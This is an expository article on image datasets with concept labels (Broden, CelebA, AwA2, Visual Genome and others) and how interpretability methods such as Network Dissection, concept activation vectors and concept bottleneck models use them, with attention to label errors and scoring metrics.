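# Image datasets with labelled concepts for analysing neural networks

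## What concept analysis needs from a dataset

A concept-labelled image dataset is a collection of images in which people or software have recorded the presence, and sometimes the position, of things that a person can name, such as stripes, wheels or a bird's yellow belly. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable, use these datasets to find out whether a neural network represents those things internally. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that researchers have chosen datasets almost entirely by which ones happened to have concept labels.

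An image enters a neural network as a grid of colour values. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, until the last layer produces the output, such as a score for each of 365 kinds of scene. The numbers in between are the network's activations, and they have no labels to show what they represent. In a convolutional network, the type that most of this work examines, a layer contains many units (or filters), and each unit produces a coarse map with one number for every patch of the image.

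A concept is a property, part, object or scene that a person can name and recognise in an image. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a survey of the field, defines it as a notion that words can describe and that someone can attach as a label to an image or a patch of one. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, also counting clusters of similar images that a network forms by itself, representative training examples, and fragments of a written description of a class. Generally, only concepts that people define in advance need annotated images.

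Supervised concept analysis starts with chosen concepts and uses images labelled for them to relate the concepts to the network's activations or outputs. Unsupervised methods look for regularities in the activations first, but someone still has to name the results, as Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that supervised methods can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for and had defined precisely enough to label. The dataset also determines what a concept means. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) treat the labelled examples as the concept's definition. If every bird labelled "yellow belly" is sitting on a branch, those examples don't distinguish the belly from the branch.

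### Three uses for the labels

Labelled concepts can be used to name single units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran trained networks over Broden, a dataset they had assembled with labels ranging from colours to scenes, and tested each unit as a possible detector of each concept. For every unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations. They enlarged the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the label map, kept the region above that level, and measured its overlap with the regions labelled with each concept, such as "lamp" or "wheel", across the whole dataset. They named the unit after the concept with the best overlap, provided the overlap passed a minimum. If a unit responds to a nameable concept that Broden lacks, it scores as poorly interpretable.

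Labels can also train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the activations of the network under study. In an example from de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, the network identifies bird species, and the probe predicts whether a yellow belly is visible. Training the probe does not change the network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), which comes from a particularly simple probe. To study stripes, they run photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network, then fit a flat boundary between the two sets of activations at one layer. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

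The vector can then be used to test whether stripes affect the network's zebra score. If *h*(*a*) is that score as a function of the activations *a*, and *v* is the CAV, the slope ∇*h*(*a*) · *v* is positive when a small step in the striped direction raises the score. Kim and colleagues compute the slope for every zebra photograph and report the share for which it is positive. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts for which this share does not differ consistently from 0.5.

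The most demanding use is to build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), as described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020), first predicts the labelled concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps the image *x* to concept values and *f* maps those values to a class. One of the paper's models estimates ten clinical quantities from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and grades the severity of arthritis from these ten numbers. A radiologist who disagrees with the bone spur estimate can replace it and see how the grade changes.

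These uses require very different labels. Matching units to concepts requires outlined regions for as many concepts as possible. A CAV needs a modest number of images, each labelled for whether it shows a single concept. Kim and colleagues collected as few as 30 images with a search engine. A bottleneck model learns from triples of image, concept values and correct answer, so every training image must be labelled for every concept. In the arthritis case, that meant labels for 36,369 X-rays.

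### Labels to learn from and labels to check against

Network Dissection uses labels only as ground truth for scoring units, not for training. Probes and bottleneck models need labels both for training and for testing on new images. Koh and colleagues report concept accuracy, for the concepts predicted by *g*, and task accuracy, for the final answer, both on held-out data. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes it a general rule to test explanations on separate images, because an explanation tested on the images that produced it will look better than it is.

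Even on new images, a probe's accuracy may not show that it has learned the intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. It then collected images that each probe had wrongly flagged, such as pictures without horses that the horse probe classified as horses, and trained a second probe with these as its only positive examples. On held-out images, the original probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained without any images of the object averaged 74%. The vectors from the original and second probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. By comparison, the similarity between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

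Some of that resemblance results from the design, because the first probe selected the images used to train the second. Still, a probe can score fairly well by recognising whatever usually appears with a horse. A dataset with only yes-or-no labels can be enough to train a probe but not to detect this problem, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the objects' outlines to check whether the probe's evidence lay inside them.

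### Granularity and the form of the label

Concept datasets differ along two axes. One is granularity, which ranges from colour, texture and material through part and object to whole scene. A single pixel can have labels at several of these levels. In Broden, for example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "black", "leg" and "cat". Granularity matters because different layers of a network tend to detect different levels of concept. Bau and colleagues found that units matching colours and textures dominate the early layers, while more detectors of objects and parts appear in the last convolutional layer. A dataset that labels only objects is therefore of little use for studying the early layers.

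The other axis is the form of the label. For example, a dataset in which most cats are not black and have visible tails might include a photograph of a black cat sitting on a windowsill and facing the camera, its tail hidden behind its body.

| Form of label | What the dataset records for this photograph |
|---|---|
| Image-level | cat: yes; black: yes; tail: no |
| Class-level | cat: yes; black: no; tail: yes, as for every other cat in the dataset |
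| Region, by mask | every pixel belonging to the left front leg |
| Region, by box | the corners of a rectangle around the head |
| Region, by keypoint | one point on the tip of the left ear; base of the tail: not visible |

An image-level label records whether a concept is present in that image. A class-level label is assigned to a class and applied to all its images. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) contrasts class-level concepts with instance-specific ones, whose values can differ between examples of the same class. The arthritis concepts are instance-specific. To remove noise from the original bird labels, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and applied the result to all its photographs. The vote also removes real differences between photographs, such as whether the tail is hidden.

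Region labels also record where a concept appears in an image. The least detailed is a keypoint, which marks a single spot, and the most detailed is a mask, which covers the whole region. The bird dataset CUB marks 15 body parts with keypoints and records whether each part is visible. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses these keypoints to check where in the image a model's evidence comes from. One can always reduce a mask to a box or to a yes-or-no label. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did the latter when they sorted images into those with and without an object. Building a mask from a less detailed label takes guesswork. Schwalbe describes one attempt, which builds approximate masks of arms, legs and other body parts from keypoints on photographs of people.

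### Overlap, rarity and misleading accuracy

The usual measure of agreement between two regions is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the mask of the cat's leg covers 400 pixels and a unit's active region covers 500, of which 300 lie on the leg. Together they cover 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 300/600 = 0.5.

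Bau and colleagues add up the shared areas and the combined areas over the dataset before dividing. If the same unit is also active on 200 pixels in a second image that has no leg in it, the score becomes 300/800, or 0.375. False alarms therefore count against a unit even in images without the concept. Their minimum score for calling a unit a detector is only 0.04, which two regions of 1,000 pixels each reach by sharing about 77. This minimum is stricter than it looks because the method limits the possible scores. A unit that is active at 0.5% of locations cannot get much above 0.05 on a concept that fills a tenth of the image area, even if all its activity falls on the concept.

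The same formula works on whole images, and Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show why it is a good one. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the first three. "Pet" is the right name for the unit and gets an IoU of 1, while "dog" gets 2/3 and "animal" gets 1/2. If the score were instead the fraction of pictures activating the unit that show the concept, "animal" would also get 1, and "dog" would if it were the fraction of the concept's pictures on which the unit fires.

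Base rate is the share of a dataset's images in which a concept is present. If 50 images out of 1,000 show stripes, the base rate of "striped" is 5%. Base rates vary widely between datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in Pascal, a collection labelled with objects and their parts, but in only 0.5% of those in the similarly labelled ADE20k. At those rates, Pascal has roughly 1,200 dog pictures and ADE20k about 100, although ADE20k is nearly twice the size.

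Accuracy can be misleading when a concept is rare. If 50 of 1,000 images contain stripes, a probe that always answers no is 95% accurate, even though it never detects stripes. A probe that finds 40 of the 50 striped images and raises 60 false alarms has clearly learned something about stripes, but it is only 93% accurate.

The common remedy is to balance the data. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) trains each probe on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, and de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe balance as the general practice for testing too. On 50 striped and 50 plain images, the accuracy of always answering "no" drops to 50%, while the working probe gets about 87%. However, balancing hides false alarms. Of the images that the probe flags, 60 of 100 are false alarms in the full set of 1,000, compared with about 3 of 43 in the balanced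 set.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured how much this matters when the aim is to name a unit. They took concepts that matched units well and corrupted the labels, either by deleting half of the positive labels or by randomly adding false ones until the number of positive labels doubled. A sound measure should drop in both tests. Plain accuracy dropped noticeably for only 24% of units after the deletions. Balanced accuracy, which weighs images with and without the concept equally, passed the deletion test but dropped for only 54% of units after the additions. IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, passed both tests.

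Average precision needs no balancing and no cut-off between yes and no. It ranks all images by the probe's score, calculates the share of true examples among the images down to each true example, and averages those shares. If a concept has three examples, ranked 1, 2 and 4, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92. A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, about 0.05 for the stripes, so raw values are not comparable between common and rare concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues correct for this with a normalised version that computes every score as if all concepts had the same base rate.

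### The datasets in use by 2022

Schwalbe's survey lists the image datasets used for supervised concept analysis until then, eighteen counting reworked versions separately, and sorts them into three groups. The large and diverse group, which suits tests on large networks and realistic tasks, consists of the object collection ImageNet, Broden and a tidied version of it, and photographs of people with labelled body parts. In the domain-specific group, five of the seven entries show faces, and the other two are the knee X-rays and CUB. The simple group, intended for first experiments, contains traffic signs, small sets of materials and colours, and computer-drawn shapes. The datasets range in size from 270 face images with masks for eyes, nose and mouth to more than three million images in ImageNet.

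Schwalbe also notes that all types of supervised concept analysis require the labour of annotating images richly and densely. Three years later, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues still describe data as the major burden of probing in general. This burden has led researchers to use labels not written by people. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes some methods that take their concept names from a language model and use CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score each image for those concepts. Schwalbe's list reflects the time it was compiled, and nearly all its labels for real photographs originally came from human annotators.

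## Recognition datasets later reused for concepts, 2009 to 2016

Most of the labels used in concept analysis are older than the field itself. Computer vision researchers collected them for programs that recognise objects, identify kinds of animal without example photographs, or search for and compare faces. The original purpose determined which words became labels and whether anyone looked at each photograph before labelling it.

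| Dataset | Collected for | Form of label | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | recognising objects | image-level category | objects |
| ImageNet Object Attributes | finding visual links between categories | image-level, judged inside a box | colour, pattern, shape, texture |
| Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) | recognising unseen classes | class-level | colour, body parts, behaviour, temperament |
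| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | recognising people | image-level | gender, facial attributes |
| CelebA | recognising facial attributes | image-level | face, hair, accessories |
| COCO body parts | detecting people and their poses | keypoints, later masks | nine body parts |
| Visual Genome | connecting images with language | named boxes | objects, parts and their attributes |

### Object names, and attributes for a few of them

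ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. Deng (2009) introduced ImageNet with 3.2 million images for 5,247 of WordNet's roughly 80,000 sets. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, helped gather the images. Because ImageNet was meant for recognising objects, each category label names the kind of object in the picture and leaves out its colour, its texture and whatever else is in view.

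The WordNet hierarchy behind ImageNet supplies coarser concepts without extra labelling, since every dalmatian is also a dog and an animal. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, took 55 such concepts from WordNet and applied them to all the images of each class. This is fairly safe, because any image correctly labelled "dalmatian" can also be labelled "animal". *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses ten ImageNet classes directly as object concepts, with 50 images each, and takes its textures and materials from other datasets.

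Labels for properties were much scarcer than labels for objects. In *From Visual Attributes to Adjectives through Decompositional Distributional Semantics*, Lazaridou, Dinu and colleagues (2015) knew of no more than 100 attributes across all public datasets that labelled individual objects rather than whole classes. Twenty-five of these come from ImageNet Object Attributes, a subset of ImageNet with 25 images for each of 384 categories. In *Attribute Learning in Large-Scale Datasets*, Russakovsky and Fei-Fei wanted to find visual connections that WordNet lacks, such as a colour or shape shared by things with unrelated meanings.

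According to ImageNet's description of the labelling, three or four workers looked only at the part of the image inside the object's box and answered yes or no for each attribute. If they disagreed, the attribute was labelled "ambiguous" for that image. Every ambiguous case later went to one more worker, and agreement among three of the four settled it, according to ImageNet's notes on the data. This reduced the number of ambiguous labels by almost 60%. A colour had to cover a significant part of the object, and any other attribute had to apply to the object as a whole, so a cat with a red collar does not count as red. Lazaridou and colleagues kept only the labels on which all annotators agreed, leaving 8,449 images with an average of 2.7 attributes each.

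de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues probed 11 of the 25 attributes, including "furry", "green", "striped" and "wet", in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network had learned to name ImageNet's objects. The probes tested whether it also represented properties that it had never been trained to name, which the object labels alone could not have shown.

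### Animals described once per class

To recognise a class without training photographs, a program needs a description of it. For example, slides by Russakovsky and Fei-Fei suggest that a program that can detect green, heads and legs should be able to identify a frog if told that frogs have those attributes. Animals with Attributes, released in 2009, was made for this task, and AwA2 is a later edition with new photographs. AwA2 has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes for each kind, according to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026).

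All photographs of the same kind of animal share one set of attribute labels. These labels derive from psychology experiments in which people rated how strongly they associated each attribute with each animal. A table of 4,250 entries (50 animals × 85 attributes) therefore replaces about 3.2 million judgements of individual photographs. The attributes were meant to tell animals apart, so they did not have to be visible. "Stripes" and "hooves" usually show in a photograph, but "fierce" does not, and "strain teeth", the plates with which some whales filter their food, rarely does.

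Some copied labels are false. Dalmatians, for example, are born white and develop their spots over the following weeks. If the dataset included a photograph of a newborn dalmatian, its label would be "spots: yes", because the class profile gives dalmatians spots. Testing on this photograph would lower the score of a probe that correctly detects no spots and raise the score of one that recognises dalmatians by other signs. Training on it would push a probe towards using those other signs.

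Marcou and colleagues use AwA2 to train concept bottleneck models. They treat the 85 attributes as a complete description because each class has its own profile, and cut them to nine to study a model that lacks some of the concepts it needs. These class profiles also make concept accuracy hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a zebra can get all 85 values right by reproducing the zebra's profile, whether or not it has detected any stripes.

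Other researchers have used AwA2's attribute words without its animal profiles. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) investigated why a classifier had mistaken an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. AwA2 has no profiles for birds, since all 50 of its animals are mammals, but they used its attribute words as their list of concepts and scored them on the photograph itself with a network trained to imitate CLIP. "Yellow", a trait of the goldfinch, counted heavily against the correct answer, and when they masked the regions matching "yellow", the classifier identified the bird correctly.

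### Faces in LFW

LFW consists of 13,233 portraits of 5,749 people, labelled with names and gender. According to Schwalbe, Kim and colleagues used the gender labels to test their concept vectors on questions of fairness. LFW also comes with 74 further attributes, which are scores from older classifiers, though they look like ordinary yes-or-no labels. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *MAAD-Face* that a positive score means yes, a negative score means no, and scores in a wide range around zero are unreliable.

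To measure label quality, Terhörst and colleagues had three people check 50 positive and 50 negative images for each attribute. The people agreed with 72% of LFW's labels, and accuracy for young age groups was close to chance. "Attractive man" was mostly attached to women's faces. Before training on LFW, Terhörst and colleagues discarded scores near zero. For each attribute, they moved the cut-off away from zero until at least nine of the ten images nearest to it had correct labels. This removed 51.7% of the labels.

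CelebA did better in the same test, with 85% agreement, although its errors were also mostly false positives. Terhörst and colleagues caution that their figures depend on three people's opinions, so the figures are best used to compare datasets.

### CelebA and its errors

CelebA has 202,599 portraits of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "bald", "smiling" and "attractive". Its creators also had the LFW images labelled with the same 40 attributes. They describe the labelling in one sentence, which credits "a professional labeling company". Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out that this description gives no procedure or estimate of accuracy.

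Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the images. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 of the 40 attributes.

| Attribute | Images on which the two people disagreed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 512 |
| Pointy nose | 490 |
| Oval face | 466 |
| Attractive | 377 |
| Big lips | 206 |
| Smiling | 141 |
| Bald | 18 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 |

For the first three attributes, the labels agreed about as often as random guesses would. All three disagreements about eyeglasses involved glasses pushed up onto the head, which a written definition could have settled.

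For a second test, Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that were copies of the same picture, often with different brightness or other edits. CelebA's own labels for the two copies contradicted each other on "pointy nose" in 860 pairs and on "eyeglasses" in 10.

The two annotators agreed on "high cheekbones" only at chance level, yet CelebA's labels for it contradict each other in just 343 of the 5,068 pairs. The company's workers were apparently following something visible in the pictures, possibly smiles, which lift the cheeks. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found a correlation of 0.68 between "high cheekbones" and "smiling". A concept vector trained on these labels may therefore partly represent smiling.

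Clearly defined attributes were sometimes mislabelled too. For the 12 attributes that people could label consistently, Wu and colleagues had two people agree on the right answer for at least 500 images with each original value. The original label was wrong for 43% of faces labelled bald, but only 0.4% of those labelled not bald. It was also wrong for 57% of faces labelled as having a goatee and 56% of those labelled as wearing a necklace. The necklace figure may be too high, because the new annotators saw cropped faces, while the company's workers may have seen a necklace in the full photograph.

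Few celebrities are bald, so these mistakes barely lower overall accuracy. But a probe needs positive examples, and about 43% of the faces labelled "bald" in CelebA have hair. For "mouth slightly open", by contrast, 21% of the negative labels were wrong and only 1.6% of the positive ones. Wu and colleagues corrected this attribute across the dataset, partly by hand and partly with classifiers. They dropped 166 unusable images and labelled 797 others "information not visible", for example where a microphone covered the mouth. CelebA's original format allows only yes or no.

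### Objections to "attractive"

The strongest objections concern labels that have no correct answer. Park and He treat the label "attractive" as a record of the annotators' taste. They sorted CelebA's other attributes into seven groups, each containing attributes that tend to occur together. They then assigned each face to the group it matched best and estimated how often faces in each group were labelled attractive.

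In a group that combines youth, makeup, jewellery and smiling, the estimate was 75% for faces labelled female and 28% for faces labelled male. In a group with grey hair, facial hair, double chins and neckties, it was 6% for female faces and 10% for male faces. Women received the label more often overall, but their rate fell further when they looked less youthful and feminine. The second group includes few women, and Park and He do not claim that two otherwise similar people would have received different labels because of their sex. They also object to "male" as a label because it records how somebody classified a face by its appearance, and cannot represent how the person identifies or anyone outside the two categories.

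The correlations matter for concept analysis even where the label is uncontroversial. "Wearing lipstick" correlates at −0.79 with "male", so a lipstick probe can score well by detecting women. Separating the two concepts requires photographs of men with lipstick and women without it. Balancing only the number of lipstick and no-lipstick images does not provide them. *Attention IoU* (2025) cites earlier work that found an extreme gender imbalance in 13 of the attributes.

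Researchers still handle the subjective attributes differently. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) uses only 28 of the 40 attributes and gives "attractive" and "blurry" as examples of subjective ones. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) separates subjective from non-subjective attributes, and its division largely matches the agreement figures of Wu and colleagues, with "pale skin" as the main exception.

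By contrast, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) includes "attractive" among its concepts. For an experiment on fairness, it also uses "high cheekbones", "oval face" and "pointy nose", the three attributes on which the two annotators agreed no better than chance. A model can learn to reproduce CelebA's labels for these attributes, but a user who wants to correct its "oval face" prediction has no clear standard to apply. Using "attractive" makes more sense in that experiment, because it simulates a hiring manager who is biased towards attractive or heavily made-up candidates and so needs a label that records a prejudice.

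### Body parts from COCO keypoints

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a dataset for detecting objects in everyday scenes. Crowd workers marked more than 1.7 million keypoints, such as eyes, wrists and ankles, on over 150,000 people. Schwalbe turned these points into masks for nine body parts, with at least 40,000 examples of each, and used them in a 2021 study of concept vectors.

A pedestrian detector may output only a person's position, so an engineer who wants to know whether it has also learned about legs needs separate labels for them. However, keypoints at the hip, knee and ankle show where a leg is but not how wide it is or how much width the trousers add. A probe that follows the leg's true outline can therefore have low overlap with the mask constructed from these keypoints, so small differences in IoU on this dataset don't mean much.

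### Free descriptions in Visual Genome

Crowd workers for Visual Genome drew boxes around objects and regions and described what was inside, choosing the names themselves instead of using a fixed list of categories. *Visual Genome* (2016) attaches each attribute to a particular object rather than to the whole image, so the labels for one photograph can include both a small dog and a large one. The attributes include colours, materials, poses ("bent"), states ("transparent") and emotions ("happy").

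In September 2026, Tang, Saini and colleagues drew 1,000 concepts from these boxes for *Capsule Lens*, a study of the regions that concepts occupy in a network's activation space. They counted an image as an example of a concept if a box with the concept's name covered at least 1% of the image, and kept the 100 images with the largest boxes for each concept. They used the activations of 50 of these images to fit a cone around the average direction, limited to a range of vector lengths, and tested it on the other 50.

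Across the image and vision-language models tested, the regions captured about 94% of the held-out examples of a concept and nearly as many images without it. On a score where 0.5 means no separation and 1 perfect separation, the visual concepts averaged between 0.50 and 0.55.

The networks may still represent the concepts. The method stretches each region until it includes every matching example, so a few unusual photographs can make it very wide. The labels may also contribute, because even after the selection of large boxes, the median box covers only 30% of its image, and the activations may reflect the rest of the picture. A missing box also doesn't prove that an object is absent, since workers described what they noticed and did not go through a checklist.

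Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset built on Visual Genome's images, addresses this last problem by also recording which attributes an object does not have. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) uses it to study how vision-language models represent objects and their properties, and fits its attribute probes on 16 positive and 16 negative examples per concept. Small samples are hard to avoid because the dataset's vocabulary is so varied. It has 927,000 labels on 261,000 objects, but half of its concepts have at most 94 training examples.

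## Broden, 2017: one dataset from colours to scenes

A narrow vocabulary leaves some units without a name and gives others the wrong one. Network Dissection gives each unit the best-matching concept available, so with only object labels, a unit that detects horizontal lines could be labelled as a detector of some object that has many of them. Something similar happened even with a broad vocabulary. People who looked at the images that most activated one unit wrote "horizontal lines", but Bau and colleagues' procedure chose "crosswalk".

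Bau and colleagues also wanted to compare layers and networks by counting how many different concepts their units match, so they needed to test colours, parts and scenes in the same way. No existing dataset had labels at every level (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*), so they merged five datasets into Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which has more than 60,000 images.

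### The five sources

| Category | Source | Form of label | Classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | ADE20K | whole image | 468 | 38 |
| Object | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | mask | 584 | 491 |
| Part | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | mask | 234 | 854 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | mask | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | Describable Textures | whole image | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | computed by a program | every pixel | 11 | 59,250 |

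ADE20K supplied the widest range of labels, with names for whole scenes and masks for objects and their parts. In photographs from the Pascal collection, Pascal-Context labels objects and Pascal-Part labels parts such as a cat's legs. OpenSurfaces marks surfaces by material. The Describable Textures Dataset assigns words such as "chequered" and "cracked" to whole pictures, most of which are close-ups of part of an object.

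Broden as a whole is more broadly and densely labelled than any single image in it. Materials come only from OpenSurfaces and textures only from Describable Textures, so a wooden table in an ADE20K photograph has no label for wood, and a sofa in an OpenSurfaces photograph has no label for the sofa. Xiao and colleagues note that even the materials in OpenSurfaces are only partly labelled. The sources also differ in what they depict, and Ramaswamy and colleagues later compared explanations produced using ADE20K with those produced using Pascal.

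### From "left front cat leg" to three labels

Consider a pixel on the front leg of a black cat. Pascal-Part labels it "left front cat leg", a description too specific to match anything in the other datasets. Bau and colleagues converted such labels in several steps:

1. They ignored distinctions of position, such as "left" and "top". A cat and a leg remain.
2. They merged labels that shared a synonym and gave each merged class a single English word. The pixel now belongs to "cat", along with cats from the other sources, and to "leg", along with legs of other kinds.
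3. They excluded 29 synonyms as too general. "Machine", for example, is a synonym for "car", and merging on that word could have put cars in the same class as sewing machines.
4. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names, based on earlier research into how people name colours. This pixel became "black".
5. They kept only labels with at least 10 images. "Cat", "leg" and "black" all qualified.

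Merging labels gives each concept more examples but removes distinctions that a network may make. For instance, Broden cannot show whether a unit responds only to front legs. A unit that detects something more specific than Broden's labels can also be misnamed. Suppose a unit covers exactly the legs of cats, and these make up a sixth of the area labelled "cat" and a tenth of the area labelled "leg". Its IoU is then 0.17 for "cat" and 0.10 for "leg", so it will be named "cat". In a similar example from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a unit that detects the leg of a wooden stool may overlap too little with "chair" to count as a detector at all.

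### Counting the concepts

The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197. Neither they nor Bau and colleagues explain the difference of 179. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) counted 682 Broden concepts with masks, but the four categories with masks (objects, parts, materials and colours) add up to 861 in the table. This difference is also 179, so the whole surplus lies in those four categories. Most likely, some words belong to two of them and are counted twice in the table but once in the total. For example, a door can be an object in a room or a part of a car.

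The average number of images per concept, shown in the table, also affects how the labels can be used. A colour appears on average in 59,250 images, nearly all of them, because almost any photograph contains a few pixels of red or brown. A yes-or-no label for "red" on a whole image would therefore be almost useless, and the colour labels are informative only at the pixel level. A scene has on average only 38 images, which is few for training a probe and testing it on new examples.

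### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Network Dissection compares a unit's most active 0.5% of locations with the labelled regions. To enlarge the coarse activation maps, Bau and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring grid points. They place each grid point at the centre of the image area that feeds into it, and only then apply the activation threshold. If *M*ₖ(*x*) is the region of image *x* where unit *k* reaches the threshold, and *L*₍c₎(*x*) is the region labelled with concept *c*, the score is

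IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*₍c₎(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*₍c₎(*x*)|

The sums cover only images that have at least one label from the same category as *c*. Without this rule, whenever a unit for sofas responded to a sofa in the images Broden takes from OpenSurfaces, the response would count as a false positive, because those images have no object labels.

Bau and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by counting its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts assigned to units that pass the IoU cut-off of 0.04.

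According to Bau and colleagues, changing the IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The activation threshold has more effect on the names given to units. Zhou and colleagues examined a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses, and with a looser threshold the best match for both was "brown". With a threshold stricter than 0.5%, the method found fewer objects.

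### Rare and small concepts

The ceiling that the activation threshold puts on IoU affects very rare concepts as well as very common ones. About 32,000 images in Broden have object labels. If a unit is active at 0.5% of the locations in these images, its active regions add up to the area of 160 whole images. The best possible match occurs when the smaller of the two areas, the unit's or the object's, lies entirely inside the larger one. The IoU is then the smaller area divided by the larger. The following objects are invented:

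| Object | Images with the object | Share of each image | Total area, in whole images | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common and large | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 0.05 |
| Fairly common, medium-sized | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.63 |
| Fairly common, small | 500 | 1% | 5 | 0.03 |
| Rare, medium-sized | 50 | 10% | 5 | 0.03 |
| At Broden's minimum, large | 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.03 |

The last three cannot reach 0.04, even if the unit covers every example perfectly, because the rest of its activity counts as false alarms. An object with only ten images would have to fill 64% of each one to reach the cut-off. The ceiling is higher for a unit that is active mostly in OpenSurfaces or Describable Textures, since those images do not count towards object scores. In general, though, Broden requires only ten images per concept, so it includes many concepts that the scoring rule can hardly ever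 match to a unit. If no unit in a network is named after one of these concepts, that is weak evidence that the network does not represent it.

Real scores are far below the ceilings for medium-sized objects. MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, published a unit-by-unit report for a layer with 256 units. Of these, 99 reached the cut-off and matched 61 different concepts. The best score was 0.19, for a unit that detects cars. Six units were named "tree" and five "grass". Objects matched 51 units and textures matched 36, but parts matched only four ("wheel", "crosswalk", "head" and "seat cushion"), although Broden has 234 classes of parts. One reason may be that most parts are small, but the network may also have few units for them.

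### What Bau and colleagues found

To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They included only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters approved 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues conclude that Broden's colours and textures can describe only a minority of units in the early layers.

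Automatic naming still worked poorly for textures in the last layer. Zhou and colleagues report that raters approved 39% of the automatic names for units that people had described as textures, compared with 75% for objects. The source of the labels may be part of the reason. For a unit that responds to rows of windows, for example, the street scenes in ADE20K have no suitable texture label, so the nearest match may come from close-ups of chequered cloth. One unit that people described as "windows" was automatically named "chequered".

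Bau and colleagues tested whether units might match concepts by chance, simply because Broden has 1,197 of them. They randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new unit a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network can be adjusted to produce exactly the same outputs. Even so, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The matches must therefore depend on how the network arranges information among its units, not just on the number of concepts. Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of a network rotated in this way, and it classified scenes with 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% using the original layer. A network can therefore lose most of its unique detectors and remain almost as accurate.

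Among networks trained on the same task, ResNet had the most unique detectors and AlexNet, a much shallower network, had the fewest. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because a scene consists of many objects, so detecting objects helps to recognise it. Broden's contents may also have contributed. ADE20K has a large vocabulary for furniture, buildings and landscapes, which suits a scene classifier. An ImageNet network may have separate units for several of the dog breeds it has to distinguish, but they would all be labelled "dog" and count as one unique detector.

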